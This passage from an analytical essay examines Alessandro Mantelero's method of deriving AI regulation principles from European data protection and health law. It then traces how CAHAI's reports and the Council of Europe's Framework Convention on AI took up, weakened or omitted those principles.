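He also suggests bans on AI technologies whose development is inconsistent with human dignity, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. He names no technology, so the suggestion amounts to banning whatever violates these values. He cites the UNESCO declaration on the human genome in support, but the declaration names a specific practice that states should not permit, reproductive cloning. In the CAHAI report he writes of "specific limitations" instead of bans, and covers the use of AI as well as its development.

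### How well do the two lists match?

Mantelero ends the chapter with a table headed "Common ground", which lists the principles of the two fields side by side. Every principle except acceptability and data minimisation has a counterpart in the other field, though some pairs are much closer than others.

The primacy of the human being and the role of experts appear in both columns. Participation in data protection is close to public debate in health law, although data protection also gives affected groups a part in risk assessment. Transparency matches the patient's right to information less closely, for the reasons given earlier.

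In other groups, the connection between the principles is hard to see. Mantelero groups accountability and digital literacy with professional standards, but accountability is about who answers for a harmful decision, digital literacy is about educating the public, and professional standards are about whether practitioners do their work competently. He also groups precaution, risk management and algorithm vigilance with beneficence, non-discrimination and equitable access, although a company that monitors its system perfectly could still deny equitable access by selling it only to the rich.

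Human control and oversight, one of the most important of the nine data protection principles, is the only one missing from the table, and Mantelero gives no reason. Health law may have no counterpart because its drafters assumed a human doctor would be in charge, but then the table should list the principle without one, as it does data minimisation. The omission is more puzzling because, in the CAHAI report, Mantelero counts human oversight among the few principles that the fields share. The report also describes beneficence and equitable access as specific to health, although both have counterparts in the chapter's table. The report compares four fields and the chapter two, which may explain why some pairs disappear in the report, but not why the chapter omits a principle common to all four fields. Mantelero most likely left it out by mistake.

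Mantelero deliberately leaves human dignity and informed consent out of the table of common ground because, he says, dignity is common to the Council of Europe's human rights instruments and consent also matters in data processing. This reasoning is strange, since both points are grounds for including them.

### How independent are the sources?

Mantelero cites the 2019 AI guidelines for all nine data protection principles, and those guidelines themselves build on a report the Council of Europe had commissioned from him. Mantelero (2018) presented the first draft of *Report on Artificial Intelligence* in June 2018 as his personal viewpoint, for the Convention 108 committee to discuss. According to the Council of Europe (2018), the draft guidelines "derive from and are built upon" his report, and the committee discussed them with him as its expert. According to their own text, the final guidelines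 also build on the report.

He had an even larger part in the 2017 big data guidelines, which he prepared himself after being appointed. *Alessandro Mantelero*, a short biography from Privacy Conference 2018, dates the appointment to 2016.

Mantelero recommended algorithm vigilance in his report, with the same comparison to pharmacovigilance. The committee put it in the guidelines, and he then cited the guidelines as a source for the principle. The committee's approval gives the principle official standing, but it is not independent evidence for it. The principle does have some outside support, since his report cites earlier work by the French data protection authority and the guidelines cite the commissioners' declaration.

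Four of the seventeen data protection items in the CAHAI report cite only the 2019 guidelines: human control, precaution, freedom of choice over the use of AI, and the right to object to systems that influence people's opinions. The chapter's restatement of the data quality principle repeats the guidelines almost word for word. Mantelero and others had therefore already done much of the contextualisation before he applied the method.

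This doesn't make the principles wrong, and some of the sources don't have the problem. States negotiated the treaties, and according to the Council of Europe, a different expert, Jeanne Bossi Malafosse, advised on the 2019 recommendation on health data. Mantelero also openly cites his 2019 report as a preliminary study.

### Does the trial validate the method?

Mantelero's claim that he can draw only "provisional conclusions" from two fields is much easier to defend than his claim that his results "appear to validate" the method.

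Mantelero chose data protection and healthcare partly because of their common ground, so finding common ground there is a weak test of his method. Some of the overlap also comes from his borrowing between the two fields. He takes the primacy of the human being from the Oviedo Convention and reads it into data protection law through human dignity. He also cites the data protection guidelines to support the health principles on acceptability and the role of experts. This borrowing partly explains two of the closest matches in his table, those on primacy and experts.

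It is also unclear what result would have counted against Mantelero's method, because the method counts as successful whether or not the two sectors' principles match. He treats matching principles as common ground and calls the others the "unique contributions" of each sector.

The trial shows at least that a lawyer can start from existing treaties and soft law and arrive at a list of proposals for AI. Many of the proposals are specific enough to argue about, and the footnotes let others check the sources. That is worth knowing, but a list can be easy to produce and still omit important things.

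Fields with less in common than data protection and healthcare are a harder test of the method. Mantelero tried it on democracy and justice in the CAHAI report and found most of the remaining gaps in those two fields. He still concluded that the results validated the method. A more convincing test would set in advance how similar two principles must be to count as a match, and would give the texts to lawyers who had no part in writing them.

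## What the Council of Europe did with the method

Mantelero finished his report on 15 June 2020, and CAHAI, the committee studying an AI treaty for the Council of Europe, took note of it in July. The report applies his method to data protection, health, democracy and justice. His yearbook chapter of the same year covers only data protection and health, often in the same words as the report. It leaves out democracy and justice, where the method had the least material to draw on.

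### Democracy and justice

Neither democracy nor justice has a treaty of its own like Convention 108+ or the Oviedo Convention. For democracy, Mantelero starts from Article 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which covers voting and taking part in public affairs. He takes most of the detail from soft law, especially a 2009 Council of Europe recommendation on electronic democracy.

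Transparency means something different here than in data protection, where it mostly helps a person understand a decision about herself. If citizens use an online platform to help draft a bill, everyone has an interest in how the software selects contributions, including people who never used the platform. Mantelero calls this the collective dimension of transparency. He favours open-source software for such platforms, and audits and certification where openness would defeat the purpose, as in crime prevention. He also wants public bodies to ask first whether they need AI for the problem.

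For elections, Mantelero starts from the media's duty to cover campaigns fairly and impartially, and derives from it a duty on social media companies to disclose the logic of the algorithms that select content. Disclosure may be a good idea, but the older rule doesn't establish a duty to do it, because a broadcaster is responsible for its own coverage, while a platform mostly ranks what other people post.

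For justice, Mantelero relies on general human rights treaties, which guarantee equality before the law and a fair hearing by an independent and impartial court. He also uses a European ethical charter on AI in judicial systems, although he otherwise sets ethical guidelines aside. He justifies this exception by saying that most of the charter concerns legal principles.

Mantelero would limit AI decisions to routine cases that depend on facts. Software could calculate compensation for an injury from the victim's financial losses, for example, but in his view it could not rethink the basis of the rule and extend compensation to other kinds of harm. Courts that relied on it might therefore stop developing the law.

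Some of his reasons are technical. He writes that machine learning systems cannot perform legal reasoning and lack the emotional intelligence that mediation requires. These claims described the systems of 2020 and are much less accurate now, so a rule based on them would need rewriting whenever the technology improved.

His other reasons would apply no matter how capable the software became, and they are much closer to the treaties he cites. A government could indirectly influence judges by choosing the software their courts had to use. A defendant cannot properly respond to the output of a secret commercial algorithm. And a flaw in a system affects everyone in similar circumstances, whereas a judge's mistake affects one case. He doubts that human oversight would remove the danger, because a judge who can reject a recommendation may still follow it to save effort.

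Mantelero separates policing software that predicts where and when crimes will happen from software that predicts who will commit them. The first can stigmatise neighbourhoods, while the second also threatens the presumption of innocence, and he finds that its demonstrated benefits do not outweigh the risk. Yet he asks lawmakers only for "careful consideration". Human rights law normally treats a disproportionate interference with a right as a violation, so his analysis seems to support a much firmer recommendation, at least until better evidence appears.

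### The proposed treaty and its reception

Mantelero found only four principles common to the fields: the primacy of the human being, individual self-determination, non-discrimination and human oversight. He therefore wanted a binding instrument to combine general provisions with specific ones for each sector. Non-binding instruments for each sector would add detail that governments could update more easily.

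CAHAI's policy group discussed the report online on 21 and 22 September 2020. Member states and observers supported its findings, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2020). In particular, they agreed that existing treaties provide a suitable common context but that a more specific binding instrument on AI was advisable. A few delegations thought the existing treaties could be enough and wanted the committee to identify the gaps, "if any", and justify a new treaty. The minutes give no names or numbers, so it is hard to tell how widespread either view was.

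The minutes also simplify the proposal. They describe a binding instrument of horizontal principles, which apply across all sectors, and non-binding texts with rules for each sector. Mantelero wanted some of the sector rules to be binding too. He had a good reason, since he had just found that transparency means different things in a hospital and a court. If only the general principle is binding, hospitals and courts don't have to follow the specific rules for applying it.

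### What the Feasibility Study kept

In the Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* of 17 December 2020, CAHAI answered the doubters. It found several gaps in the law, though no legal vacuum. For example, Convention 108+ protects people only when someone processes their personal data, but AI can harm them even when no one does. The convention's protection against automated decisions covers only those made solely by a machine, so an organisation might avoid it by having an employee glance at the result.

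The committee cited Mantelero's report to argue that existing treaties do not always provide adequate safeguards and do not secure human control and transparency, and that ethical guidelines lack the universal reach of human rights. It also adopted an approach very similar to contextualisation. It suggested using the right to a fair trial to derive a right to examine and challenge evidence produced by AI, and the right to non-discrimination to derive a duty to look for and reduce unjust bias throughout a system's life. The committee cited Mantelero for this approach alongside other authors, including Catelijne Muller, another of its consultants.

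A footnote in the Council of Europe's study attributes the committee's list of principles to a report by two other consultants, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, and to the committee's own discussions, rather than to Mantelero. Ienca and Vayena had reviewed 116 documents on ethical AI, of which just over half mentioned respect for human rights. The committee used this survey of ethical guidelines to choose its principles, although Mantelero had wanted to start from human rights treaties instead.

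This was only a partial defeat for Mantelero, because the committee listed rights and state obligations under each of its nine principles, often with the relevant article of the European Convention on Human Rights. It had little choice, since the guidelines could provide general principles for a treaty but not much of its content. Ienca and Vayena found that the guidelines agreed on those principles but disagreed sharply about what to do in practice. For transparency, the most common principle, it was unclear whether developers should publish their source code, open their training data to auditors or do something else.

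Still, the choice of source weakened Mantelero's main argument for the method, which was that states had already accepted the underlying principles. The committee could say this of the right to a fair trial, but not of every heading it took from the survey.

The committee improved on Mantelero's version of precaution. He treated risk and uncertainty as mutually exclusive, whereas the Council of Europe's study recommends precaution when both are high. The study also mentions prohibition as a possible response, which gives lawmakers a better idea of what precaution might involve.

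### The 2021 blueprint

The study left open whether the treaty should be an ordinary convention or a framework convention. An ordinary convention can give people specific rights, while a framework convention sets broad principles and aims that people generally cannot rely on until their state passes laws to carry them out. The committee thought a detailed treaty might put states off, and noted that the Oviedo Convention already worked much like a framework convention, with later protocols on subjects such as cloning. Mantelero had also pointed to biomedicine as a model for adding instruments later.

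The committee adopted its final proposals at a meeting that ended on 2 December 2021. The Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2021) recommended one binding instrument for all sectors, with other instruments, binding or not, for particular sectors where needed. The committee wanted the main treaty to leave out the specifics of public services such as healthcare and education, so the treaty would contain no health provisions of the kind Mantelero had derived from the Oviedo Convention.

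Two of the proposals nevertheless resemble his method. The committee suggested modelling a provision on public debate on Article 28 of the Oviedo Convention, from which Mantelero had derived the same principle for AI. It also wanted rules on data quality and security to build on Convention 108 and its modernised version. But the committee does not credit him with either idea, and lawyers at the Council of Europe already knew their own treaties. The resemblance shows that the technique was useful to treaty drafters, but it is poor evidence that they got it from him.

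The committee was also more cautious than Mantelero about restating rights. The Council of Europe's paper recommends tailoring a right to AI only if careful examination shows that the existing standard does not give enough protection. This makes gap analysis a condition for contextualisation. The condition seems sensible because having two versions of the same right can lead to legal disputes.

### Mantelero's "regulatory paradox"

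By 2022 Mantelero was disappointed that, in his view, both the EU and the Council of Europe had abandoned the idea of common principles for AI and turned to preventing risks. He called it a regulatory paradox that Europe had put general legal principles into voluntary ethical guidelines, while its proposals for binding law dealt with bans, risk management and product checks. He thought the problem was worse in the EU and blamed concern about competition and the weakness of Europe's AI industry.

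Mantelero criticized risk management for leaving out wider questions about AI's role in society. He did not object to the approach itself, and had developed his own method of human rights impact assessment. He compared the situation to early data protection law, which began with the dangers of large databases and acquired a fuller set of principles later. He suggested that AI law might develop the same way, and that his method for deriving principles could then be useful.

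His verdict holds up fairly well for the EU. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts systems by risk. It mentions the seven principles of the EU's expert group only in a recital, an introductory passage that creates no obligations of its own.

Mantelero's conclusion was already doubtful in the Council of Europe's case when he published it. The Council's 2021 proposals include a chapter on fundamental principles and recommend provisions on equal treatment, transparency, accountability and human oversight. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report on the treaty (2024), its member governments then told the negotiators to include "general common principles".

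### The principles in the Framework Convention

The resulting Framework Convention has a chapter of seven principles: human dignity and individual autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability and responsibility, equality and non-discrimination, privacy and data protection, reliability, and safe innovation. Other chapters deal with democracy, remedies and risk management. The table compares the treaty with the main principles on Mantelero's lists for data protection and health.

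| Mantelero's principle | Closest provision in the Framework Convention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Primacy of the human being | Respect for human dignity and individual autonomy (Article 7) | Matched |
| Accountability | Accountability and responsibility for harmful effects (Article 9) | Matched |
| Non-discrimination | Equality and the prohibition of discrimination (Article 10) | Matched, but nothing specific on health predictions |
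| Risk management and algorithm vigilance | Repeated assessment, monitoring and documentation of risks (Article 16) | Matched |
| Transparency | Adequate requirements for the context (Article 8), information for contesting decisions (Article 14) and notice of AI (Article 15) | Weakened |
| Human control and oversight | Adequate oversight for the context (Article 8) | Weakened |
| Data minimisation and quality | Privacy safeguards (Article 11) and possible quality requirements (Article 12) | Weakened |
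| Participation | Attention to the views of affected people, where appropriate (Article 16) | Weakened |
| Public debate | A duty to seek to ensure public discussion (Article 19) | Weakened |
| Precaution | No express provision | Absent |
| Independent expert committees | No express provision | Absent |
| Beneficence and acceptability | No express provision | Absent |

Mantelero was wrong to think that the Council of Europe had given up on principles. Most of his data protection principles have some counterpart in the treaty. The missing ones include two from health law, as expected, since the committee left healthcare to other instruments. The treaty covers democracy and justice better, although his own results were thinnest there. Article 5 protects democratic institutions, judicial independence and people's ability to form opinions freely.

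The weakening is easiest to see in the right to know that one is dealing with an AI system. In June 2020, Mantelero gave this right to everyone who interacts directly with such a system. In December, CAHAI gave particular weight to cases where people might mistake the system for a human, and noted that the Council's 2019 data protection guidelines had also recommended such a right. Those guidelines built on an earlier report of Mantelero's, so he may have influenced CAHAI's study indirectly. A year later, the committee still called it a right but allowed necessary and proportionate exceptions. The treaty replaced the individual right with a duty on each state to "seek to ensure" that people receive notice, as appropriate for the context.

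The treaty is also weaker on private companies. In 2021 the committee wanted it to cover public and private bodies alike, but the principles in the final text bind public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, according to the Council of Europe, each state declares whether it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary. Many of Mantelero's restated principles, by contrast, were addressed directly to developers and service providers. States need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence.

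The looser wording is probably due in part to the number and variety of states that negotiated it. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe took part, including the United States, Japan and Canada, and so did the EU. The Council of Europe says it gave states flexibility partly because their legal systems differ. Mantelero claimed that only human rights could provide a universal reference for AI regulation, but the two treaties he relied on most, Convention 108 and the Oviedo Convention, are European, and so is much of the soft law that supplied the detail. The United States and Japan are parties to neither, so tracing a principle to those treaties would not have shown that either country had already agreed to it.

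The Framework Convention's drafters kept its principles general so that states could apply them flexibly as circumstances change. Mantelero had warned against leaving principles this general, and saw contextualisation as the main contribution of his report. The convention provides some context in its provisions on remedies and risk, but leaves most of it to each state. A government can meet its obligations with new laws, existing laws or, in some cases, administrative guidance. Two states could therefore accept the same principle of transparency and give their citizens very different amounts of information.

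Mantelero's influence on the treaty is difficult to determine. The Council of Europe lists seven sets of AI instruments that the negotiators took into account, including the OECD's and UNESCO's recommendations and the EU's AI Act. His report is not on the list, but the list covers official texts, not consultants' studies. The documents support the conclusion that he helped CAHAI argue that existing law had gaps and that a binding instrument could fill them, and that the committee's work led to the treaty. They don't show that any of the treaty's principles came from his lists.

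### Adapted rights or new ones?

Mantelero and the treaty's drafters agree that AI does not require a new set of human rights. In 2022 he welcomed the fact that neither European body seemed to be planning one. He thought adapting existing rights could often give enough protection, and that some proposed additions, such as a right to digital identity, were too immature to put into law. The Council of Europe likewise states that no provision of the Framework Convention is meant to create new human rights.

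The Council of Europe's own feasibility study contains a good counterexample. Suppose an online shop's AI system finds that users of a certain web browser are willing to pay more, and the shop raises its prices for them. Discrimination law protects people on grounds such as sex and ethnic origin, but not choice of browser. Restating the existing rule for AI, however carefully, would not help these customers, because the original rule never covered them.

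The study cites a proposal by Janneke Gerards and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius to close this gap with a general ban on discrimination, which people could invoke in national courts against public and private bodies. The ban could be called an adapted old right, since the right to equal treatment already exists, or a new right, since it would give customers a claim they do not have now. The label matters less than Mantelero's discussion suggests, because lawmakers who adapt a right far enough to cover the browser case impose a new duty on the shop and need to defend it as one.
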